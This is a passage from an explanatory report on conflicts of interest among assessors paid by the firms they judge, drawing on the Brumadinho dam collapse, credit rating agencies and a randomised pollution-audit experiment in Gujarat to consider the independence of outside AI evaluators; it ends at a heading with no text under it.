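# Independence and capture of outsourced compliance officers, and what the evidence means for AI auditors

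## Assessors paid by those they assess

Many laws and contracts require an organisation to have an outsider judge its conduct, products or finances. This section uses "assessor" for any such outsider, including auditors, credit rating agencies, safety inspectors, consultants and data protection officers. Usually, the organisation being assessed (the client) chooses the assessor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The people who rely on the result, such as investors, regulators or people living below a dam, usually have no part in the contract.

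An assessor paid by the party it assesses has a conflict of interest, because it stands to gain from an inaccurate conclusion. That conflict does not show that any particular judgement was wrong. An assessor is captured when its conclusions regularly serve the client instead of the people who rely on them. A safeguard is a rule or arrangement meant to stop a conflict of interest from distorting an assessment.

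Companies that build the most capable AI models now bring in outside evaluators, and lawmakers have begun to give such evaluators an official role. The companies often choose the evaluators, pay them or control their access to the model. Anyone who relies on the evaluators' verdicts therefore faces a question that investors and regulators have long faced with older kinds of assessor, which is whether assessors can judge a company impartially when they depend on it.

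### The Brumadinho dam certificate

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. *When commodity traders get caught*, by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, puts the death toll at 272, counting two victims' pregnancies. Brazilian rules required the dam's owner, the mining company Vale, to file a regular declaration on whether the dam was stable, signed jointly with an outside auditor. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had signed declarations in June and September 2018 that the dam was stable.

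*Relatório Final*, the final report by Brazil's federal comptroller (CGU) on Vale's filings, reconstructs how the June declaration came about. The dispute concerned the dam's safety factor, the ratio of the forces holding it together to the forces pushing it apart. A dam with a ratio above 1 is standing for now, but engineers ask for an extra margin. Witnesses told the CGU that good practice called for at least 1.3 when water cannot drain out of the waste fast enough. TÜV SÜD's team calculated 1.09 for that condition.

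On 13 May 2018 Makoto Namba, one of the team, wrote to a colleague that the dam would probably not pass. He wrote that strictly speaking they could not sign, and that a refusal would halt all work at the mine. A Vale coordinator had already telephoned to ask how the study was going, and had mentioned that a different firm was going to sign for another Vale dam that also fell short, based on promised improvements. TÜV SÜD then adopted a minimum of 1.05, and the dam passed. An engineer at another consultancy testified that Namba told him he had to lower the figure or the dam would not have passed. The scientific article that TÜV SÜD cited in support compares two methods of calculation and sets no minimum. An inquiry commissioned by Vale's board found that TÜV SÜD had not used the 1.05 criterion in its reviews of other Vale dams at the time.

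TÜV SÜD had a lot of business to lose. BBC's *Brazil dam* put its contracts with Vale at and around the site at €4 million. One of them, signed in December 2017, was to assess the risk that the waste would liquefy and propose remedies. Müller-Hoff (2020), in *Was the Brumadinho dam failure caused by a "normalisation of deviance"?*, cited the board inquiry's finding that TÜV SÜD took on a consulting contract considerably larger than the audit at about the same time. The inquiry warned that this practice could lead firms to compromise their audits to keep Vale's goodwill.

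Prosecutors alleged that Vale dropped its previous auditor, Tractebel, because it refused to certify the dam, and that Vale had replaced reluctant auditors on other occasions (Insurance Journal, 2019). This is called opinion shopping, where a client seeks several assessors' views and hires the most favourable assessor. Accounts of Tractebel's departure differ on the timing. The CGU says TÜV SÜD replaced Tractebel before the June declaration, while Public Eye dates Tractebel's refusal to September. Prosecutors also alleged, in a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Vale executives pressed Namba to sign "or risk losing the contract".

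Vale contested nearly all of this. It told the CGU that it and Tractebel had jointly agreed to change the auditor, and that no conflict of interest could arise because the questions were technical. It also argued that any financial interest TÜV SÜD had would have favored refusing to sign, since closing the dam would have created more engineering work. That last argument has some force, but only if Vale would have given the extra work to the firm that had just stopped its mine. The CGU concluded that both companies understood at the time that the declaration should have been negative. It expressly left open whether the declarations were connected to the collapse.

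The authorities fined Vale, and the federal government's legal service advised rejecting the company's appeal (AGU, 2023). Criminal guilt is still undecided. Munich prosecutors said in May 2026 that they expected to finish their investigation by the end of the year or early in 2027 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Engineers who certified the dam were to give evidence in Munich, according to a 1 December report (Nascimento, 2026, *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*). TÜV SÜD denies legal liability.

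### Three occupations

Much of the evidence on paid assessors concerns three occupations other than the engineers who certify dams. Their terms of engagement differ in ways that matter later in this report.

| | Outsourced data protection officer | Compliance consultant | Credit rating agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Advises on and monitors the handling of personal data | Writes and tests a firm's procedures for obeying the law; may serve as its chief compliance officer | Publishes a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay |
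| Who hires | The organisation that handles the data | The firm, sometimes on a regulator's order | Usually the borrower, or the bank arranging the deal |
| Who pays | The same organisation | The firm | Usually the borrower |
| Who relies on the result | People whose data the organisation holds, data protection authorities, management | Management, regulators, the firm's customers | Investors, lenders, regulators |
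| Who can end the engagement | The organisation, though not as punishment for doing the job | The firm, or the regulator where it ordered the engagement | The borrower, by taking its next deal elsewhere |

EU law requires public bodies, and organisations whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data, to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). The DPO may be an employee or an outsider on a service contract. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, reported on how this works in practice in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Several authorities worried that external DPOs take on too many clients to give each one enough time. Some law firms serve as a client's DPO and are also asked to defend that client in court over data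 protection. In one case, the same external DPO served a company and a contractor whose data handling the company had to check. One authority reasoned that a DPO may hesitate to criticise a client that controls the DPO's budget, for fear of cuts. This is plausible, but the authority gave no measurements to support it.

Compliance consultants do work that ranges from writing a manual to taking over a whole function. In the United States, every investment adviser registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, must name a chief compliance officer. Smaller advisers often fill the post with an outside consultant who does the same job at several other firms. The consultant may spend part of the year drafting a client's procedures and part reviewing whether they work. Regulators sometimes order a firm that has broken the rules to hire a consultant. The firm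 still pays, but it has less freedom over whom it hires and when the work ends.

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds and other debts. They once earned their money mainly from investors but now earn it mainly from borrowers. The resulting pressure is easiest to see in securities built from bundles of mortgages. To earn the top grade, such a security needs a cushion, known as credit enhancement, that absorbs losses before investors lose anything. A smaller cushion makes the deal more profitable for the bank that arranges it, so an agency that requires less has an advantage in winning the work.

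In May 2004, an S&P employee reported in an email that the agency had lost a huge mortgage deal to Moody's because of a large difference in the credit support the two agencies required. The employee wanted S&P to address this before the next deals came up. The email, which the Center for Public Integrity quoted, is among the exhibits of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Moody's faced the same pressure. Its chief executive, Ray McDaniel, wrote in 2007 that the market "actually penalizes quality" in awarding rating work, according to *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. He also set his team leaders targets for both rating quality and market share.

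A rating agency certifies by publishing a verdict that strangers act on, whereas a DPO mostly advises and monitors, and much of that work stays inside the organisation. If a certifier is captured, it issues a favourable verdict, which others can eventually compare with what happened to the bond. A captured adviser may raise fewer objections, or raise them so gently that management can ignore them, and outsiders would not know that an objection was missing. Compliance consultants do both kinds of work, as did TÜV SÜD at Brumadinho, where it advised Vale on how to reduce the risk of liquefaction while deciding whether that risk should prevent certification.

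### Favour, bias and lack of skill

An assessor may be too lenient with a client for several reasons. It may know the right verdict and give a different one, as the CGU believed TÜV SÜD had done. Similarly, an S&P employee wrote in 2005 that a new ratings model could have come out months earlier "if we didn't have to massage" the figures for riskier mortgages to preserve market share.

An assessor may also come to believe the convenient answer. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign coalition, reproduced an email from a senior Moody's officer about the bankers, borrowers and investors who constantly pitch their case to analysts. The officer wrote that all of them have reasonable arguments, and that their "views can color credit judgment, sometimes improving it, other times degrading it". An analyst who hears the client's side every week, and seldom hears from those who will bear the loss,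 may come to favour the client without lying and while still feeling objective.

An assessor may also fail because it lacks the skill, time or access to find the truth. *Rating agencies under fire again in Congress*, also in Risk.net, reports that the Senate subcommittee blamed the rating agencies' failings partly on "error, incompetence, delay". At Brumadinho, Vale had a panel of independent experts, and argued that the panel had approved TÜV SÜD's studies. Panel members testified that they had visited the dam and sat through short presentations by Vale's staff and contractors. One member said these lasted half an hour to an hour per topic, and another said that he had never had the opportunity to analyse the structure. Such a panel could miss a weak dam even if no member favoured Vale.

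These causes are difficult to tell apart from outside. In March 2019 TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could no longer confirm the stability of nine dams, because its calculations had rested on "optimistic choices of parameters". An engineer might choose an optimistic parameter to please a client, out of sincere optimism, or because better data were missing. The direction of the errors is one clue, since incompetence alone should produce mistakes both for and against the client, while favour and bias produce mistakes that help the client. This clue fails where the client controls the information, because even an honest assessor will then tend to err in the client's favour. Vale recorded a drilling incident at the dam in June 2018 at level 6 on its internal scale but reported it to the regulator as a zero.

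These causes call for different remedies. The threat of a lawsuit may deter an engineer who knows that the certificate is false, but it will do much less to change the behavior of an analyst who believes in the rating. Having someone else pay the assessor may help with both the engineer and the analyst, but it does nothing for a panel that has only an hour to review the slides. More training and fuller access would help that panel, but might only make a dishonest assessor better at finding a defensible excuse.

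### The safeguards

Ten kinds of safeguard recur in the evidence:

- Appointment by someone other than the client. A regulator, a court or a lottery picks the assessor, so the client cannot reward leniency by hiring the same firm again.
- Payment by someone other than the client. The money comes from the users of the assessment, from public funds or from a pool to which all clients contribute. This can exist without independent appointment, and the reverse is also possible.
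- Limits on side business. The assessor may not sell the client other services, such as consulting, or may sell only so much.
- Rotation. The client must replace the assessor, or the individual in charge, after a set period.
- Cooling-off periods. A person must wait before moving from the assessor to a job with the client, or from the client to a post judging it.
- Disclosure. The assessor or the client publishes fees, methods, other business ties or past errors, and leaves readers to make allowances.
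- Protection from dismissal. The client may not remove or penalise an assessor for doing the job. EU law gives DPOs this protection. It is less clear how much it helps an outside DPO whose contract simply runs out.
- Back-checks. Someone else measures a sample of the same cases a second time and compares the results.
- Licensing. A public authority decides who may do the work and can withdraw permission. Brazilian authorities barred TÜV SÜD from issuing new certifications in May 2019, after the collapse.
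- Legal liability. People who relied on a bad assessment can sue, or the state can prosecute. By January 2024 more than 1,400 plaintiffs were claiming over €582 million from TÜV SÜD in Munich, according to Public Eye, with the case still undecided five years after the disaster.

Reputation may be a weak further protection against false verdicts. It is often proposed on the theory that an assessor caught giving one will lose customers, but that loss depends on the market, and no regulator can simply impose it. After the dam collapse, TÜV SÜD's chief executive said the disaster had not damaged the company's order intake, according to Engineering News' *TÜV SÜD pulls out of dam safety checks after Brazil disaster*.

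### What it means for a safeguard to hold up

A safeguard works if it makes assessments more accurate. To show this, a researcher needs an independent check on the assessments, such as later defaults on the bonds an agency rated or a second measurement of emissions from the same factory chimney. The researcher also needs a comparison with assessors who worked without the safeguard, either at the same time or before it was introduced.

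Stricter inspections are not necessarily more accurate. Suppose that 10 dams in 100 are unsafe, and a captured inspector passes them all. After a reform, the inspector fails 40, including all 10 unsafe ones. The reform has removed the dangerous errors but added 30 costly ones, because 30 sound dams now fail. Whether the reform is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so readers can't judge it from a study that reports only the rise in failures.

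Compliance with a rule is even weaker evidence. Vale had regular internal and external audits, a panel of outside experts and a signed declaration for the dam. But an inquiry commissioned by its own board found that the company had given priority to obtaining the declarations, regardless of the dam's actual condition.

Evidence on protection from dismissal is also hard to interpret. In the EDPB's survey, the share of respondents reporting that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job ranged from zero to 4.35 per cent across countries. Most respondents were the organisations themselves, which have little reason to report this. Even if the figures are accurate, they could mean either that DPOs object freely because the law protects them or that they seldom say anything that would make a client want to dismiss them.

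## Economic models of the paid assessor

Rating agencies accused of leniency before the 2008 financial crisis replied that they would never risk their reputation for a fee. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) is one of several papers that model when this reply holds. Most such models concern credit ratings, but the basic reasoning applies to any assessor that wants to stay in business. A model can show which facts the reply depends on, and researchers can then look for those facts in data, but the model alone cannot establish how real assessors behave.

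### When honesty pays

Suppose an assessor finds that a client's product falls short of the standard, and knows that the client will leave if it says so. Let G be the gain from pleasing the client, meaning everything the assessor would earn from it after a favourable verdict but not after an unfavourable one. Let p be the chance that outsiders discover the verdict was false. Let L be the value today of the future business that the assessor would then lose. An assessor that cares only about money stays honest if:

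p × L > G

Take an inspection firm whose future profits are worth $50 million today. One client accounts for 2 per cent of them, so G is $1 million. The client's faulty product has a 20 per cent chance of failing visibly, and if it fails, there is an even chance that outsiders trace the failure to a false verdict. That makes p 10 per cent. Exposure would cost the firm half its future business, so L is $25 million. The expected loss from a false verdict is $2.5 million, which is more than the client is worth, and the firm stays honest. Fairly small changes reverse the result:

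| Case | Gain (G) | Chance of exposure (p) | Loss if exposed (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1m | 10% | $25m | $2.5m | Yes |
| Client five times larger | $5m | 10% | $25m | $2.5m | No |
| Exposure comes ten years later | $1m | 10% | $9.6m | $0.96m | No, narrowly |
| Exposure less likely | $1m | 3% | $25m | $0.75m | No |
| Larger client, but more checking | $5m | 25% | $25m | $6.25m | Yes |

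The delay matters because the firm keeps its full income until the error comes to light. The table assumes a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, so the firm values $1.10 a year from now the same as $1 today. At that rate, a loss ten years away counts for about 39 per cent of its size. The last row shows how back-checks could offset the influence of a large client. A regulator can use the same calculation to decide how often to repeat the work of any kind of assessor, including evaluators of AI models.

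If the firm has a 10 per cent chance of exposure and would then lose half its business, its expected loss is 5 per cent of its profits, so it can afford to lose any client worth less than that. *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2010) describes how rating agencies moved towards that kind of limit. When they mostly rated corporate bonds, each client brought in less than 1 per cent of their business. By 2007, twelve banks arranged more than 80 per cent of mortgage-backed securities, and the largest, Lehman Brothers, arranged 10.8 per cent. If such deals made up half of an agency's profit, losing Lehman would have cost it about 5.4 per cent of that profit.

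The manager who decides on a grade may weigh the gains and losses differently from the company. Coffee cites a former managing director at Moody's, who testified that a manager would be out of a job after even a small loss of market share. The manager therefore risks losing a salary now, whereas the damage from a false grade comes later and falls mostly on the company.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro derive a version of the same condition for rating agencies in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012). They assume that once an investment defaults, investors can tell perfectly whether the agency lied, which they admit is "somewhat extreme". A false verdict often looks like an honest mistake, as TÜV SÜD's optimistic parameters did, and any doubt about whether the assessor lied lowers p.

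How much an assessor would lose if exposed also depends on why people buy its verdicts. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit rating industry*, contrast two views. One is that ratings are valuable because investors trust the agency, so a scandal would ruin it. The other is that ratings are valuable because regulations restrict many institutions to highly rated bonds. The agency then sells something closer to a licence, which clients need whether or not anyone trusts the agency. Jeon and Lovo see some truth in both views, and observe that the main agencies stayed very powerful after the crisis had damaged their reputations. If exposure cost the inspection firm only 5 per cent of its business, its expected loss would fall to $250,000, and it would profit from giving even the small client a false verdict.

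This helps explain why economists disagree about reputation. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, conclude from their own model that reputation keeps ratings sound. According to Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Cole and Cooley blame the distorted ratings of the crisis more on regulators' reliance on ratings than on payment by borrowers. Their view is compatible with the honesty condition, because when the law guarantees demand for a certificate, L is small and reputation gives little incentive for honesty.

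Assessors also have a reputation with clients. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, point out that an agency may want investors to think it is tough and clients to think it is lenient. A generous verdict that only other clients notice may bring in business.

### When one line of business dominates

The condition above treats reputation as a fixed sum that exposure destroys, but Mathis and colleagues let it grow and shrink over time. Their model has one agency, and investors do not know which of two types it is. A committed agency always reports what it finds, while an opportunistic one reports whatever earns it the most in the long run. Investors watch how rated deals turn out and revise their estimate of the agency's type. As Jeon and Lovo explain, the agency can charge more for a good rating as its reputation for commitment improves. It earns nothing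 from a bad rating, because the deal does not go ahead.

Mathis and colleagues find that reputation keeps the opportunistic agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise, there is always some chance that it will be too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings.

In this model, an agency is most likely to give false top grades when its reputation is strongest. While investors are unsure about an agency, each honest report makes it look more committed to honesty and raises its future fees. Once they are almost convinced, another honest report adds little, and the agency can charge more than ever for a false top grade. Bolton and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which an agency builds a reputation through accuracy and later cashes it in. On this account, a long clean record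 is weak evidence of how an assessor will behave when offered a lucrative new line of work.

Income from other business can give a rating agency a reason to rate mortgage deals honestly. In a simplified example, suppose that honesty would cost the agency 30 per cent of its profit from mortgage deals, and that inflating those ratings carries a 10 per cent chance of losing the entire business. Honesty is more profitable if 10 per cent of total profit is more than 30 per cent of mortgage profit, so mortgage deals must make up less than a third of total profit. Other income has this effect only if a scandal over mortgage ratings would also drive away customers for corporate bond ratings, rather than those customers judging the two lines separately.

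### Honest raters and inflated ratings

Ratings can be too high even when no rater lies. In their 2009 model of opinion shopping, Skreta and Veldkamp assume that every agency gives an unbiased forecast, one as likely to be too harsh as too generous. The client sees the forecasts and decides which to publish.

If two rating agencies are each wrong by one grade, too high half the time and too low half the time, each has an average error of zero. But if their errors are independent and a client publishes only the higher rating, that rating will be one grade too high three times out of four and one grade too low the rest of the time. On average, it will be half a grade too high. With three such agencies to choose from, the bias rises to three quarters of a grade. With two agencies that are each wrong by three grades, it is one and a half grades.

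Skreta and Veldkamp use that last effect to explain why ratings became inflated when they did. Borrowers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without an obvious upward bias. When securities became more complex, honest forecasts of their value differed more, which made it worthwhile to shop for the highest rating.

Jeon and Lovo quote congressional testimony by Coffee that a client paid a credit rating agency one fee to learn its likely rating and a second fee to have the agency issue it. A client that disliked the likely rating could easily keep it from investors by not paying the second fee.

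Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies a client had approached, but they usually don't, so a client with one good rating looks the same as a client that has hidden a bad one. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh describe another model in which investors are fully rational and know that clients shop. Published ratings are still biased in that model, but prices are not, because investors discount the ratings. The harm from shopping therefore depends on how many users take a verdict at face value. Shopping also needs a different remedy from lying. Checking each agency's forecasts against outcomes would find nothing wrong, but requiring clients to publish every opinion they obtain would remove the bias.

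### Competition, trusting users and booms

Bolton and colleagues model both lying by rating agencies and shopping for ratings by their clients. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency receives an imperfect signal of which it is. The agency sets its fee, looks at the signal and shows the client a report. The client pays only if it publishes the report. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while trusting investors believe any published rating. The trusting investors may be pension fund managers with little reason to question a rating, because their pay barely depends on how the investments turn out or because they are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds.

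No client pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency's gain from falsely giving a good one is the whole fee. Trusting investors raise that fee, because they buy more of a highly rated investment and pay more for it. An agency is therefore more likely to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting. Better analysis makes a good rating more valuable to these investors, which increases the temptation to inflate, but it also means that a deal the agency judges to be bad is more likely to default and expose the lie.

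In a boom, more investors take ratings on trust and fewer deals default, so lying is more profitable and less risky for a rating agency. Bolton and colleagues add a two-period version in which the agency has future profits to protect only in the first period. It stays honest in that period only if the weight it gives to later profits exceeds one divided by the chance of exposure. If that chance is one in ten, it must give later profits more than ten times the weight of present ones. This condition is easier to meet at the start of a boom than at the end. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a reputation also varies with the competition for skilled analysts.

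In their model, adding a second agency can leave investors worse off, because the client decides which ratings investors see. Suppose half of 100 deals are good, and each agency is honest and judges four deals in five correctly. With one agency, 40 good deals and 10 bad ones get a good rating, so 20 per cent of the good ratings are wrong. With two agencies working independently, a client needs only one favourable report, so 48 good deals and 18 bad ones can show a good rating, and 27 per cent of those deals are bad. An investor who treats every published good rating alike is therefore worse off than with one agency.

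Bolton and colleagues measure efficiency as the total gain to investors, clients and agencies. One honest agency is more efficient than two honest agencies, but two honest agencies are more efficient than one that inflates its ratings. Shopping for ratings therefore does less harm than inflating them.

The effect of competition on whether agencies lie is less clear in their model. A second agency lowers the fee that a false rating can earn, but it also lowers the future profits that an agency would lose if caught. In the two-period version these effects cancel out, so an agency is honest under the same condition whether or not it has a competitor. Competition is harmful in this model because clients can shop for favorable ratings. If the law required clients to buy ratings from both agencies, neither agency would gain by lying, no client could hide a bad report, and investors would have more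 information than a single agency could give them.

Competition can also do damage even without trusting investors. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, everyone is rational and the agency's only temptation is to shirk, because nobody can observe its effort. Competition lowers fees, so agencies put less effort into each rating. Jeon and Lovo show in an earlier model that a new entrant that must build a reputation quickly to survive cannot credibly promise to be truthful, whereas a patient monopolist can. Sangiorgi and Spatt argue, however, that competition encourages accuracy, because agencies have to care about looking better than their rivals. Theory alone does not settle which effect is stronger.

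### Other ways to pay

If the problem is that clients pay their assessors, an obvious remedy is to charge the people who rely on the assessments instead. In the credit rating business, this is called investor-pays, and the usual arrangement, in which the borrower pays, is called issuer-pays. The agencies used investor-pays until the early 1970s. Jeon and Lovo attribute the change partly to fast photocopiers, which let investors read the rating books without subscribing.

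A rating is hard to sell because people can use it without paying. Sangiorgi and Spatt attribute part of the difficulty to a problem described by the economist Kenneth Arrow, that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it and has no reason to pay for it afterwards.

Jeon and Lovo put the typical fee for rating a $200 million ten-year corporate bond at $80,000 to $100,000. Suppose a proper analysis costs $90,000 and is worth $2,000 to each of 100 investors. It is worth doing, since the total benefit is $200,000. But if only 40 investors subscribe and the rest obtain a copy, the agency can collect at most $80,000, so it will either skip the rating or do a cheaper one. This free-rider problem leads to too little analysis even if the agency is honest.

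Investors can free-ride without copying the rating, because subscribers' trades move the bond's price, which reveals part of what they know. According to Sangiorgi and Spatt, an agency that sells to investors therefore gains from keeping prices uninformative, because this makes its ratings more valuable. They count openness as an advantage of the issuer-pays model. The problem is worse in some markets than in others. Veldkamp and Kurlat (2011) find that most investors will buy the rating themselves when an asset has many potential investors, and that the borrower will want to provide one when it has few.

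Investors may not want accurate ratings either. An insurer or pension fund that may hold only highly rated bonds has more choice when ratings are generous, and a downgrade may force it to sell a bond at a bad time. If such an investor were an agency's largest subscriber, the honesty condition would apply to it as it does to a large client. This is an inference from the rules on what institutions may hold, and it doesn't show that subscribers put as much pressure on agencies as borrowers do.

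Kashyap and Kovrijnykh compare credit ratings ordered and paid for by the borrower with those ordered and paid for by investors, leaving aside free-riding and ratings shopping. Ratings contain larger errors when the borrower orders them, and under both arrangements the errors are larger than would be best for society. But investors also order some ratings that are not worth their cost. The total benefit can be higher under either arrangement, depending on how promising the project initially looked.

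Coffee accepts that a system in which investors pay for ratings is unlikely to develop without government help, because people can use ratings for free. For the first rating of a complex security, he considers a compromise in which the bank arranging the deal pays and investors choose the agency. The bank is the easiest party to collect fees from, and under this arrangement it could not reward a lenient agency by hiring it.

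Another option is to let the client keep paying but require payment before the agency reaches a verdict. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to lie, since it keeps the fee whatever the verdict. Clients can still shop for a favorable rating unless they must also disclose every rating they pay for. With both rules in place, the outcome in the model is the best that the agencies' information allows. But Bolton and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. An agency that has already been paid may do as little work as possible, so somebody has to check its methods. And a client that comes back every year can still punish a harsh verdict by going elsewhere next time.

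Kashyap and Kovrijnykh work out what kind of fee would make an agency put in the effort. If good projects succeed with probability g and bad ones with probability b, the answer depends on whether the chance that the project is good, before anyone has studied it, is above or below this threshold:

1 / (1 + √(g/b))

If good projects succeed 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent, when the agency should be paid depends on whether the project has more than a 40 per cent chance of being good before it is rated. If it does, the agency should earn its fee only if it gives a high rating and the project then succeeds. Otherwise, it should earn the fee only for a low rating. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh treat these fees as a stand-in for reputation, where an agency that turns out to be right can charge more next time, and do not expect anyone to write such contracts.

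Bizzotto and Vigier, in *Fees, Reputation and Information Production in the Credit Rating Industry*, find that up-front fees do more good than fees that depend on the result when information is cheap to gather. In other cases, result-based fees can do more good because they give the rating agency a reason to investigate.

### Predictions that data can test

If competition harms ratings, they should become more generous and worse at predicting defaults as a new agency gains market share. Researchers could later test this as Fitch grew. Bolton and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether any decline comes from clients shopping for ratings or from pressure on the agencies themselves. Moody's and S&P rate nearly every rated corporate bond, so corporate borrowers have little room to shop, and a decline in the quality of their ratings would point to pressure on the agencies. In markets where clients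 can shop, securities with only one published rating should turn out worse than those with several.

These models imply that large and frequent clients receive better grades than their products deserve. To support this, a study would have to show both that these clients receive better grades and that their securities later do worse than similarly rated securities from small clients. Better grades alone would not be enough, because large clients may simply have better products.

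The effect of an assessor's side business should depend on who buys it. Consulting sold to a client under assessment adds to G, so an assessor that earns $1 million from certifying a client and $4 million from advising it is in the same position as the firm with the larger client in the table. Income from unrelated customers adds to L, provided they would also leave after a scandal. Bias should therefore increase with how much a given client spends on other services, not with the assessor's total consulting income. A ban on all consulting might even remove income from unrelated customers that was keeping the assessor honest.

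Up-front fees should reduce errors in the client's favour. If they also lead assessors to work less, errors in both directions should become more common, so a study that counted only lenient verdicts would miss the loss of accuracy.

These predictions are hard to apply to an assessor that publishes nothing. If an outside DPO fails to object, nobody outside the organisation is likely to find out, so p may be close to zero. The people whose data are at stake never see a verdict, so they cannot be trusting or sophisticated about it. A client also cannot compare draft opinions before hiring a DPO and would have to rely on what other clients say. A reputation for being easy to work with could then be worth more to a DPO than one for strictness.

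Such advisers may face less pressure than a rating agency in one respect. When bonds with an inflated rating default, the borrower has already sold them and investors take the loss. A company that breaks data protection law may have to pay the fine itself, which gives it some reason to want a candid adviser. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the company thinks a fine is.

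## Randomised and laboratory experiments

In ordinary markets, clients and assessors choose each other, so it is hard to learn how an assessor would behave under a different contract. Dirty factories may look for lenient auditors, for example, and comparing lenient and strict auditors then also means comparing dirty and clean factories. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who works under which rules. The groups then start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the rules are responsible.

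In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They compared auditors hired by the factories themselves with auditors working under a set of reforms, and had other people remeasure the same pollution. Laboratory studies are less realistic, but they can change one rule at a time, whereas the Gujarat experiment changed several at once.

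### Gujarat's audit market

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

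The court had included several safeguards. Auditors needed a licence, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reporting. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a full audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The Board considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board did not follow up on them.

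### The four reforms

The researchers worked with the Board and chose small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned half of 633 plants to the reforms, then dropped any that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria in both groups. That left 233 plants under the reforms and 240 under the old system. Most were textile factories. The reforms had four parts:

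- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of research money. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
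- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Together, these reforms changed every part of the honesty condition (p × L > G). Random assignment and pooled fees removed most of the gain (G), because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with a new contract, though it could still offer a bribe. Back-checks made exposure (p) more likely. The higher fee gave auditors more to lose (L), but perhaps not much more. Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, but the fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher.

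### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this could happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' figures with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85 in every 100 readings as within the legal limit. The back-checks found that only 56 were, so auditors had falsely passed about 29.

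The auditors' figures also clustered just below the legal limit. For particulate matter, the fine particles and droplets that come out of a boiler chimney, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as emitting between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum. Back-checks put only 19 per cent of plants in that range. They found 59 per cent above the limit, compared with 7 per cent in the audits.

The clustering alone would not prove that auditors made up their figures. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to pass, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. But the back-checks did not cluster in the same place, as they would have in either case.

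Back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. The researchers explain that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. Some of the errors made clients look dirtier than they were, which suggests that auditors were saving money as well as favouring their clients.

The reforms made the reports much more accurate:

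| Difference between audits and back-checks | Old system | Reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings reported as within the limit, per 100 | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Extra readings reported as just below the limit, per 100 | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

False passes fell by 81 per cent, but auditors under the reforms still reported too many readings just below the limit. For particulate matter, 39 per cent of their readings were in that range, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

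Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare these firms with themselves. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant was under the reforms. This suggests that the reforms changed how firms reported, and did not only attract more honest firms. A similar comparison using the gap between audits and back-checks was less certain, because far fewer readings had a matching back-check.

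The back-checks are an imperfect test of auditors' honesty because auditors arranged their visits in advance. A plant could run its pollution controls for the visit and switch them off afterwards, so an honest auditor's reading would be lower than the later back-check. This could explain some of the false passes under the old system, but not why there were so many fewer under the reforms, when plants also knew when the auditor was coming.

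### What the plants did

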